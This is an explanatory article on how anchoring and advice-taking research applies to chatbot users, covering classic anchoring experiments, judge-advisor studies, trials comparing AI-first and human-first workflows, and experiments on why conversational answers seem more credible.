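# How Conversational AI Passes Anchoring and Other Cognitive Biases to Its Users

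## What are anchoring and advice-taking, and how are they measured?

Anchoring is the pull of a person's judgement towards a number, answer or draft they saw beforehand, which psychologists call the anchor. The anchor can come from a chatbot, a language model (LLM) that people use through conversation. Suppose a woman with no figure in mind asks a chatbot how many hours to set aside for repainting her flat. It answers 60, and she plans for 55 because her flat is fairly small. Had it answered 30, she might have planned for 35 because her ceilings are high. In both cases she would have considered her own flat and still ended up near the chatbot's number.

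Psychologists studied such cases for decades before chatbots existed, in research on anchoring and on advice-taking. Anchoring experiments typically use numbers that give the participant little or no useful information, while advice-taking experiments use estimates from another person or a computer program, which are usually informative. The woman with the flat fits both, since she saw the chatbot's figure before she had judged anything, and the figure was probably worth something as advice.

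### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an article on heuristics, the mental short cuts that usually work well but lead to predictable errors. They spun a wheel in front of participants that was numbered from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Each participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

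People can also supply the anchor themselves. In the same article, Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in rising order. Five seconds is enough for a few multiplications from the left, which produce a larger number in the falling sequence. The median estimate was 2,250 for the falling sequence and 512 for the rising one. The correct answer is 40,320.

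To compare the pull across questions, researchers use the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median under high anchor − median under low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or 0.36, so the gap between the two median estimates was a little over a third of the gap between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the medians are as far apart as the anchors.

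The index depends on sensible anchors. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman chose them using a calibration group that answered every question without seeing an anchor. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of that group's estimates and the high anchor at the 85th, so that the anchors for different questions were about equally extreme. Researchers can also convert each anchored estimate into a percentile of the calibration group's estimates and pool the results across questions.

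These measures all apply to groups. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that existing measures of an individual's susceptibility are not reliable. Claims that a certain personality or level of ability protects a person from anchoring therefore warrant some suspicion.

### How well the effect replicates

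Anchoring has held up better than many findings of its age. In their meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found an average difference between groups of 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' g). That is large by the usual conventions, and it stayed large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

The average covers very different situations, though. The effect was weaker, or absent, when participants came across a number without comparing anything to it, when the anchor was on a different dimension from the judgement, and when the anchor was a random number. An earlier version of the work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes a new preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. The effect also varied there with how much people knew about the subject and how extreme the anchor was. Paying people for accuracy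 made no clear difference in that experiment, although the pooled studies suggest that it helps.

So the wheel, the textbook case, belongs to a comparatively weak kind of anchoring, but even plainly random numbers can shift estimates. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had 512 people in Prague draw numbers between 1 and 1,000 from an on-screen slot machine and compare each number with the size in metres of some object, such as the Eiffel Tower or a waterfall. Participants had no reason to take the numbers as hints, yet their later estimates were about 234 metres higher for the highest possible anchor than for the lowest, an index of roughly 0.23. That figure comes from a regression, whereas the wheel's 0.36 comes from medians.

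### Why a first number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later proposed that people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Because a range of values seems plausible, people who start from a high anchor stop at the top of the range and those who start from a low one stop at the bottom. For instance, people guessing the freezing point of vodka start from water's 0 °C and adjust downwards, but not far enough.

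Some evidence fits this account well. People who report their steps one by one describe a series of moves away from the anchor. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people stop early because they avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. In one of its experiments, participants were less likely to adjust by 6 units or more when the rules permitted at most 6 than when they permitted up to 15. Both rules allowed an adjustment of 6, but under the tighter rule it was the most extreme one possible.

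The account also makes a prediction about time, and here it does badly. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, wrote the process down as a series of jumps. If a person makes up to *n* jumps of equal size *s*, with a pause *p* before each, then the distance from the anchor after time *t* is

adjustment(t) = ⌊t/p⌋ · s while t < n · p, and n · s from then on,

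where the brackets round down to a whole number of jumps. With jumps of 5 units, pauses of 2 seconds and at most four jumps, a person has moved 5 units after 3 seconds and 20 units after 8. Anyone who has to answer early should therefore land closer to the anchor.

Röseler's team tested whether time pressure affects anchoring in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect; the pooled correlation was 0.02. The first study is not very convincing by itself, because participants with a time limit did not report feeling more hurried than the others. In the fourth, which is more convincing, the time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, and the anchors influenced both groups about equally. The team rejects the idea that people adjust only away from the anchor, but still thinks that some model of adjustment, perhaps one that includes moves back toward the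 anchor, is the most promising.

In their studies, anchoring was strong when people typed a number into an open field, but it disappeared in the two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two options. Many questions that people ask a chatbot do not end in a typed number either, so the classic effect sizes may not carry over.

A rival account, selective accessibility, attributes anchoring to memory. To decide whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres, a person considers whether it could be 800 metres tall, which brings to mind facts that fit a very tall tower. Those facts are still easy to recall when the person then estimates the height. *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, by Strack and Mussweiler, supported this account with three studies. In one of them, the strength of anchoring depended on whether the facts recalled during the comparison applied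 to the later question. The account also implies that an anchor should have no effect if the later question would bring the same facts to mind anyway, and Bahník and Strack (2016) reported evidence for this in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*.

Later tests found evidence against the selective accessibility theory. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its central findings. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* tested the theory more directly by having people compare a category with an anchor and then name an example from the category. If the anchor brings fitting cases to mind, a high anchor should lead people to name large examples, but it did not.

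Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed a third mechanism, scale distortion, in which the anchor changes how large other numbers seem without changing beliefs about the object. After a person has thought about 800 metres, 300 metres seems small, so they give a bigger number for a tower they consider tall. This explains odd findings such as an estimate of a raccoon's weight shifting a later estimate of a giraffe's weight, even though the first provides no information about the second. Bahník designed the slot-machine experiment to test this account. Participants made all thirteen comparisons before all thirteen estimates, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Any distortion should have come from the last number a participant had dealt with, but that number had little effect, while the anchor from twelve questions earlier had a clear one.

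None of the three accounts explains everything, and more than one process may be at work. A much simpler explanation is that people may move towards a number because they think it is informative. Experimenters try to exclude this by using random numbers from wheels and slot machines. It is usually reasonable to think a chatbot's answer is informative, and research on advice directly addresses how people respond to such information.

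### Judge-advisor experiments and the weight of advice

Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced the judge-advisor experiment in 1995. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) describes the procedure. One participant, the judge, makes an estimate alone, receives an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer for which the judge alone is responsible. The advisor need not be in the room, and in many of these experiments the advice is a list of computer-generated numbers or of estimates from earlier participants.

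The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a neighbour of the woman with the flat first guesses 40 hours for the same job, then reads the chatbot's 60, and settles on 55. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted it fully. The weight is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate, and negative if the judge moves away from the advice. Researchers commonly reset negative values to zero, which makes people look slightly more receptive than they are.

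How much weight would be right? Assume that the judge's errors and the advisor's are independent, and that neither leans consistently high or low. Let *s* be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the judge's errors and *a* that of the advisor's. An answer that gives the advice weight *w* then has an error variance of (1 − w)²s² + w²a², which is smallest at

w = s² / (s² + a²).

For a judge and an advisor of equal skill, this comes to 0.5, the average of the two estimates. People usually give advice less weight, with a mean of about 0.4 across published experiments. This tendency to favour one's own opinion over advice is called egocentric discounting, and Treffenstädt counts it among the most robust findings in the field. It appears with both novice and expert advisors, and even when the advice is a statistical forecast that is more accurate than the judge's own estimates and the judge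 sees the outcomes. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the advisor's. Another is that they overrate their own judgement.

An average weight can hide differences in how people respond to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues reanalysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies and separated people who declined the advice, adopted it outright or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies more people declined than compromised. A mean weight of 0.4 could come from a group in which everyone moves 40 per cent of the way towards the advice, or from one in which four people in ten copy it and six ignore it. If the advice is wrong, only the second group includes people who adopt the wrong answer outright.

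People discount good advice, but they also fail to discount worthless advice fully. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (2017), told judges that the advice they were about to see was useless. In four experiments the judges' estimates still moved towards the advice, even after the researchers allowed for any deliberate use of it. The researchers attribute this remaining shift to anchoring, and found that it was the same whether the advice was good or bad. An earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("the overuse of invalid advice"), reports the same failure with numbers that the judges believed were random output from a computer.

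*Advice taking under uncertainty* compares anchoring and advice-taking in four experiments that presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. Participants gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still shifted their final answers. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a human or a computer. The likeliest explanation is that advice works in two ways: people deliberately consider the source, which they tend to weigh too lightly, and the number also anchors them, even when they have good reasons to ignore it.

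### When the anchor carries information

The number on a rigged wheel is irrelevant to a question about the United Nations, so any influence it has on an estimate is an error. Most anchors outside the laboratory do carry relevant information. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of a buyer who starts from the price of a three-bedroom house when deciding what to offer for the four-bedroom house next door. That price is a sensible starting point, and the buyer only has to decide how far to adjust it.

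A chatbot's answer usually carries some information, like the neighbour's house and unlike the wheel, so moving towards it is not in itself a sign of bias. Anchoring is a bias in the strict sense only when the anchor pulls an estimate further than its information justifies. In the formula above, the best weight depends heavily on the chatbot's accuracy. If the neighbour's guesses about painting are typically off by 20 hours and the chatbot's by 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8, and the neighbour's 0.75 was about right. If the chatbot's guesses are typically off by 40 hours, the best weight falls to 0.2, and 0.75 is far too high. In practice the user seldom knows which case applies, which is one reason researchers dispute whether following AI advice should be called a bias at all.

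An LLM writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities based on its training and the conversation so far. This process favours text that reads like a good answer, but a wrong figure can read as smoothly as a right one. The figure may also depend on the user, because a number they typed earlier can anchor the model.

In research on people who work with machines, automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of checking it or looking for other evidence. It overlaps with anchoring, but one can occur without the other. The woman who cut 60 hours to 55 was anchored, although she brought in a fact of her own, whereas someone who copies 60 into the calendar without thinking shows automation bias. The weight of advice cannot identify automation bias by itself, because a person who checks the figure carefully and finds it correct also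 ends with a weight of 1.

Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. To measure both, an experiment has to include right and wrong answers from the model. If every answer is wrong, participants who reject whatever the model says will appear to have the best judgment.

The order of work also limits what researchers can measure. The neighbour worked human-first, recording a guess before seeing the chatbot's, so researchers can calculate the weight given to the chatbot's answer. They can't do this for the woman with the flat, because she worked AI-first and had no earlier guess to compare. To measure how far the chatbot shifted the estimates of people like her, they have to show different answers to different groups, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel, or compare her group with one that never saw an answer.

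## Does a chatbot's first answer pull the user's judgement towards it?

If a chatbot's first answer pulls users towards it, people who see its figure before judging, like the woman with the flat, should end up closer to that figure than people who have already made their own estimate, like her neighbour. Researchers test this by giving two groups the same AI help and varying only when they see it. Groups that see the AI's answer first do tend to end up closer to it, although the difference can be small, and moving closer to the AI sometimes improves their judgement.

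An early answer can affect a later judgement in several ways. It can serve as a starting point, as the chatbot's 60 hours did for the woman. It can narrow the alternatives a person considers, because someone who has just read four reasons for a claim may find it harder to think of a fifth. It also changes the task from producing an answer to checking one. The woman would otherwise have had to count rooms and coats of paint to produce an estimate, but with the chatbot's figure in front of her, she only had to decide whether it sounded right. Checking takes less work but rules out fewer answers. Estimates of 40, 50 and 60 hours may all sound right for a small flat, so she is likely to accept whichever one the chatbot offers.

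### Radiologists who saw the AI before or after their own reading

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared showing people an AI's output before and after they made their own judgement. They tested 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, who read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. The study predates the wide use of chatbots, and its AI tool was an image classifier that gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60 per cent or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them.

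Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91 per cent of findings in the AI-first group and 89 per cent in the human-first group. Both figures are high partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays, so the radiologist and the AI usually both answered no. The difference is clearer for findings with a red triangle. The AI-first group reported 71 per cent of those as present, and the human-first group 65 per cent.

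Findings just below the 60 per cent cut-off are much like those just above it, but only those above get a triangle, so comparing the two gives a sharper test of the triangle's influence. In the AI-first group, radiologists reported 20 per cent of the findings just below the cut-off and 48 per cent of those just above. In the human-first group, the figures were 25 and 40 per cent. The triangle therefore influenced both groups, but it had more influence on the radiologists who saw it from the start.

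The AI-first group also agreed more with the AI's mistakes. Fogliato's team looked separately at findings on which experts seldom disagree, since the correct answer is most reliable there. When the AI was right about these, the AI-first group was right 96 per cent of the time and the human-first group 94 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was right 62 per cent of the time and the human-first group 66 per cent. These gaps are uncertain because the study had so few radiologists, but both fit what anchoring predicts. The AI was right on 94 per cent of all findings, more than either group, so agreeing with it did little harm overall. The AI-first group finished at 91 per cent accuracy and the human-first group at 90.

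The order hardly mattered for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported 67 per cent of the flagged critical findings when the AI's results came first and 65 per cent when they came second. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76 and 65 per cent. The radiologists may have looked more carefully when the dog's life was at risk.

The human-first group barely used the AI. Its members changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses and revised only about 5 per cent of those that conflicted with the AI's. They rated its help as useful on 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent in the AI-first group. This looks like a strong case of the egocentric discounting seen in research on advice. People who commit first are less exposed to the AI's anchor, but they may stick to their own answer even when it is wrong.

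### Doctors who consulted a chatbot first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) examined the same question in doctors using an LLM. The trial gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

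The chatbot was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised with a long prompt. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and could read the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before writing their own answers. In the human-first group, 43 doctors answered with the usual resources, such as PubMed and Google, and then pasted in both the case and their answers. They received the model's analysis and a table comparing it with their answers, and then either kept or revised those answers.

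The AI-first group scored 85 per cent on average and the human-first group 82 per cent. The human-first doctors had scored 75 per cent with conventional resources alone, before they turned to the model. Both groups therefore scored higher than doctors working without the model, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. Everett's team had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

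The groups did differ on the part of the test closest to treatment, the final diagnosis and next steps, where the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). The groups scored similarly on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. The 8.9-point difference warrants some caution because it comes from a secondary analysis that used a simple t-test on individual cases and did not account for each doctor contributing several.

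If the gap is real, the model's accuracy is an obvious explanation. The model alone averaged 87 per cent, 12 points above the unaided doctors, so doctors whose answers moved towards the model's would usually have scored higher. But the trial did not measure how closely each doctor's final answer followed the model's, so this is an inference.

Doctors who answered before consulting the model did not always benefit from it. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of these human-first cases (36 per cent) and fell in 12 (8 per cent), by one point out of four in eleven cases and by two in the other. The 8 per cent does not show that answering first is a disadvantage, because the AI-first doctors gave no earlier answers to compare with their final ones. The model may have misled them just as often, but the data would not show it.

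The sample also limits how widely these results apply. Nearly all the doctors were internists at a few academic hospitals, they had volunteered for a study of AI, and only about 8 per cent had never used a generative model. The researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five people to one order or the other, which gives less protection against chance differences between the groups than assigning individuals. Six doctors in the human-first group did not fully follow the procedure; some pasted in the case without their own answers. A written vignette also supplies the history and test results that a doctor in a clinic has to collect. Everett and colleagues present the trial as exploratory.

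### How the doctor's answer changed the model's

When users answer first and then paste their answer into a chatbot, that answer can anchor the model, which could not happen with the radiologists' classifier. The prompt in the trial instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's assessment, but the doctor's diagnoses were already in the input and could influence the entire analysis.

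The person running the sessions noticed signs of this in the transcripts, and Everett and colleagues checked it afterwards. They randomly sampled 29 cases from each group, all from two of the six vignettes. They extracted the diagnoses by hand and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each of a doctor's diagnoses appeared in the chatbot's list in the same or equivalent words. AI-first doctors had recorded no initial diagnoses, so the researchers compared the chatbot's lists in those cases with the initial diagnoses of human-first doctors. That comparison shows how much overlap to expect when the chatbot has not seen the doctor's list.

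The chatbot's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 human-first cases (48 per cent) and 1 of 29 AI-first cases (3 per cent). For next steps, complete overlap occurred in 52 per cent of human-first cases and 24 per cent of AI-first cases. The gap in diagnoses is too wide to attribute to chance, even in a sample this small. It is unclear how far the result generalises, because it rests on two vignettes, one customised model and an LLM as the judge. Counting only complete overlap may also make the gap look larger than counting individual diagnoses would.

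A doctor's diagnosis may be correct, so repeating it is not an error in itself. But if three of the five places on the chatbot's list repeat the doctor's own ideas, at most two are left for something the doctor had missed. The doctor may also mistake the repetition for a second opinion when it partly restates the doctor's own view.

The human-first doctors saw the model's answer later, and that answer was probably also less independent of their own. Either difference could have produced the 8.9-point gap between the two orders. In the radiology experiment, only the timing varied, because the classifier's output didn't depend on what the radiologist had written. A doctor using a chatbot could get closer to that arrangement by writing an answer elsewhere and pasting in only the case.

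### First arguments and first ideas

A diagnosis usually has a correct answer, which a good model will often find. Essays and brainstorming have no single correct answer, so the risk there is that the chatbot's early suggestions replace ideas the person would have had alone.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people play members of a city council. Participants wrote an essay on whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the water supply, using seven documents of uneven quality. Some had 10 minutes and others had 30. They could ask a chatbot about the documents for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of their trustworthiness, and lost points for errors, fabrications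 and repetition.

| Chatbot available | Mean score with 10 minutes | Mean score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When time was short, starting with the chatbot helped. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored higher on average, although no difference between any two groups was statistically significant at that length. The firmer result is that 20 more minutes added three to four points for people who began alone, but about one point or less for people who began with the chatbot.

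Copying does not explain this, as no more than 15 per cent of any group pasted the chatbot's text into their essays. Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. Essays from the longer session contained about two more of these among people who began alone, but only 0.28 more with early access and 0.07 more with constant access. This measure somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a participant's own argument did not count if the chatbot also mentioned it, and a chatbot that is available for longer mentions more arguments. The total number of arguments still follows the same order. In the 30-minute sessions, essays averaged 4.6 arguments with early access and 4.4 with constant access, compared with 5.3 with late access and 5.1 without the chatbot.

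Both the early-access and late-access groups had 20 minutes without the chatbot, but the early-access group had theirs after using it. They did not catch up in that time. One possible reason is that they anchored on the chatbot's arguments. Another is that they knew the documents less well. When asked later to recall the main ideas of the seven documents, they scored 2.2, compared with 3.0 for people who never had the chatbot. Someone who starts from a summary may have less material for further arguments, whether or not the summary anchors them, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

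In creativity research, fixation means getting stuck on an example and producing variations of it. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, looked for it in 60 people who had to think of points supporting a health claim, such as the claim that urine does not soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the beginning. The others could use it only after writing at least three ideas of their own.

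The AI-first group's final ideas shared more vocabulary with the model's suggestions than the human-first group's did, scoring 0.90 against 0.65 on the researchers' similarity index. The AI-first group also submitted fewer ideas, 3.9 on average against 5.6, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). One AI-first participant wrote that "it was difficult to think of something more creative than AI".

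The design makes some of this difference almost inevitable. People who must write three ideas before seeing the model's will probably submit some that did not come from it, even if the model fully influences the rest. Each person's ideas were also not significantly more varied in one group than in the other. Qin and colleagues therefore show that the order affects where the ideas come from, but not that it affects how varied they are.

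### Suggested labels and grades

Much office and research work consists of sorting material into categories, and an LLM can suggest a category for a person to approve. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this arrangement on 410 online workers. The workers' main task was to tag 200 excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19 with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw suggestions from an LLM, and others worked unaided.

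Without suggestions, the majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent. With suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the interface displayed them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this rise. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers but did not finish faster, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

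The workers were interpreting what people meant, and they often disagreed even when unaided, so there is no independent set of correct tags to show how many of the adopted ones were wrong. But the suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude from the tags. Unaided workers tagged 4 excerpts as showing someone who based a vaccine decision on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions tagged 19, which moved that motive from the rarest in its category to joint second most common.

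Labels from people who have seen a model's suggestions are also a less reliable test of that model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the human tags using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds tags that people did not choose or misses tags that they did. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against the tags of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. When five people have read the same suggestion, their judgements are no longer independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right.

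A suggested grade can also sway experts, even when they can see evidence against it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* reports a preregistered experiment in which teachers saw a deliberately wrong score alongside student work before giving their own mark. According to PsyPost, the suggested score was always 5 out of 10, for work that deserved either an 8 or a 2, and a checklist showed which parts of the answer were correct. Some teachers believed the score came from a person and others believed it came from an AI. When the score was too harsh, the marks of teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22 per cent further from the fair mark than those of the other group. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Since all the teachers saw the same number, the comparison isolates the effect of the label and does not measure the score's full effect. The result suggests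 that the same anchor can be harder to correct when people think it came from a machine, at least for some errors.

### When it helps to see the answer first

Whether extra agreement is good or bad depends on how often the AI is right in the cases where it and the person would otherwise disagree. For yes-or-no questions this is easy to work out. Let *D* be the share of all cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and *q* the share of those disagreements in which the AI is right. Suppose that showing the AI's answer first raises the rate at which people adopt it in these cases by an amount *d*, equally for right and wrong answers. Each switch to a right answer is a gain and each switch to a wrong one is a loss, so

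change in accuracy = D × d × (2q − 1).

The result is positive if *q* is above one half and negative if it is below.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic values for *D* and *q*. It combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. It disagreed with the person and was right in 21 per cent of all cases, and it disagreed and was wrong in 13 per cent. That makes *D* 0.34 and *q* about 0.62. If showing the AI's answer first raised adoption by 10 percentage points, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.8 points. With a weaker AI and a *q* of 0.4, the same increase in adoption would lower accuracy by 0.7 points. A clear shift towards the AI can therefore leave average accuracy almost unchanged, much as it did among the radiologists, so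 an experiment that finds no difference in accuracy does not rule out anchoring.

The formula assumes that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, but in practice they can tell the two apart a little. In the data of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34 per cent of cases when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Always switching to the AI's answer in a disagreement would have made them right about 62 per cent of the time, while their actual choices made them right about 52 per cent of the time. On these tasks, people made more mistakes by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice.

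*q* depends on the person as well as the AI, so the AI's overall accuracy does not settle which order is better. An experienced decorator who disagrees with the chatbot about the flat is probably right and loses little by estimating first. Someone who has never painted a room is probably wrong if they disagree, and may do better starting from the chatbot's 60.

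## Does the conversational form make an answer more believable?

Whether people believe a chatbot's answer may depend on its form as well as its content. The same estimate of 60 hours for painting a flat could appear as a line on a web page, a message typed out on the screen, or a sentence in a friendly voice. Researchers test the effect of form by presenting the same content in different ways. Their experiments suggest that a conversational form makes false statements somewhat more believable. However, most of these experiments asked people only to rate information, not to act on it, and a change in ratings does not always lead to a change in decisions.

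### The same text as a page, a chat and a voice

Comparing whole products does not show whether the conversational form itself makes an answer more believable. In *Trusting the Search*, a laboratory study by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), 21 people trusted health information from ChatGPT more than information from Google, but the two also gave them different information, which could explain the difference in trust.

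In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) removed that difference in two preregistered experiments with 556 and 666 people in the UK. Everyone received short answers to general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read them on a Wikipedia page, another watched a recording of ChatGPT typing them out, and a third watched a video of the voice assistant Alexa speaking them. Half of each person's answers were accurate. The other half contained two to four errors, some of which people could catch without knowing the subject, such as the advice to make loud noises when meeting a wolf so that it would not notice you.

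Participants then rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. They found the answers more credible in the two conversational forms than on the page. Presentation accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 3 per cent in the second (partial eta squared, which excludes variation due to the other factors in the design).

The form also affected how well people told accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and this interaction accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in one experiment and 2 per cent in the other. In both, people who heard the answers were worse at this than people who read the page. The evidence on typed chat is weaker, because people who watched it did significantly worse than readers of the page in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.212). Removing the brand names for half the participants in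 the second experiment made no difference, so the reputations of ChatGPT and Wikipedia do not explain the results.

Anderl and colleagues suggest that reading helps people spot errors because they can go back over the text. Conversation makes errors harder to spot because people bring to it the habits they have for talking with each other, including the assumption that the other party is trying to tell the truth. A typed chat can be reread but also brings out these habits, so its answers would be more believable than static text and less believable than speech. The participants only watched recordings and did not ask questions themselves. The researchers expect the conversational effect to be stronger in real use, but they did not test this.

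A later experiment found a similar pattern without any typing or speech. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) showed 405 people still images of four health texts in Polish, laid out as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. Two of the texts were false. One promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80 per cent of people with high blood pressure need no medication.

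On a credibility scale from 1 to 5, the false texts averaged 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a chat and 2.83 as a forum post. The true texts averaged between 3.09 and 3.20 in all three formats. The chat format therefore removed some of the doubt about the false texts but made little difference to the true ones. The forum posts showed this effect more strongly, so it does not depend on AI. However, the formats also differed in other ways, since the forum post had a username that hinted at medical expertise and the article had a photograph. The comparison also rests on only two false texts, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

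### Distrusting the chatbot but believing the answer

Participants in a study by Anderl's team said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots and voice assistants. Yet they found a given text more credible when it came from a chatbot or a voice assistant.

In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested the source and the presentation separately. They gave 1,059 people in Germany correct information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some believed it came from a chatbot called ChatAI, and others believed it came from a scientist. Within each group, some saw the whole text at once under headings, while others saw it appear gradually as a chat with typing indicators.

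Participants rated the scientist as more trustworthy than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96). But both sources seemed more trustworthy and objective, and their information more credible, in an unfolding chat than in static text. The researchers had expected the chat format to make the sources seem less objective. They suggest that a quick reply may look honest because it leaves little time to make up something misleading.

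All the sunscreen information was correct, so this experiment cannot show whether the chat made errors harder to spot. Its results also do not fully match the Polish ones, where the format made no difference for true texts. The Polish participants saw still images, so watching an answer appear in real time may explain the difference, but neither experiment tested that.

In an earlier experiment with 508 people, Greussing and colleagues added a notice warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Both ratings were much more closely related to participants' existing attitudes towards chatbots. More than half the participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had been told about the data, but excluding them did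 not change the result. The notice may have been too general, since it gave readers no reason to doubt one sentence more than another.

Conversation can also make people more critical, at least of missing information. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people learned about a restaurant from either a conversation or a listing like those on the review site Yelp, and in some versions the restaurant's grade was missing. Those who heard the conversation were more likely to mention the missing grade and reacted more negatively to its absence. An unanswered question is easy to notice, but when a chatbot makes up a figure, the user sees no gap.

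### Fluency, voice and a human-like manner

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in a message, and people tend to find easy messages more credible. In both of Anderl's experiments, participants who found the answers easier to follow also rated them more credible. But fluency cannot explain the effect of the voice. In the first experiment, people found the spoken answers hardest to follow, rating them 5.61 for ease on a seven-point scale against about 5.96 for both kinds of text, and still rated them the most credible.

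Anderl and colleagues also measured social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. In the first experiment, it averaged 2.49 for the page, 3.41 for the voice and 3.72 for the typed chat. Social presence could help explain why both conversational forms were more credible than the page, but not why the voice was more credible than the chat. A simpler possibility is that a listener can't check a spoken sentence against the one before it. The researchers did not vary fluency or social presence independently, so the correlations may have other causes.

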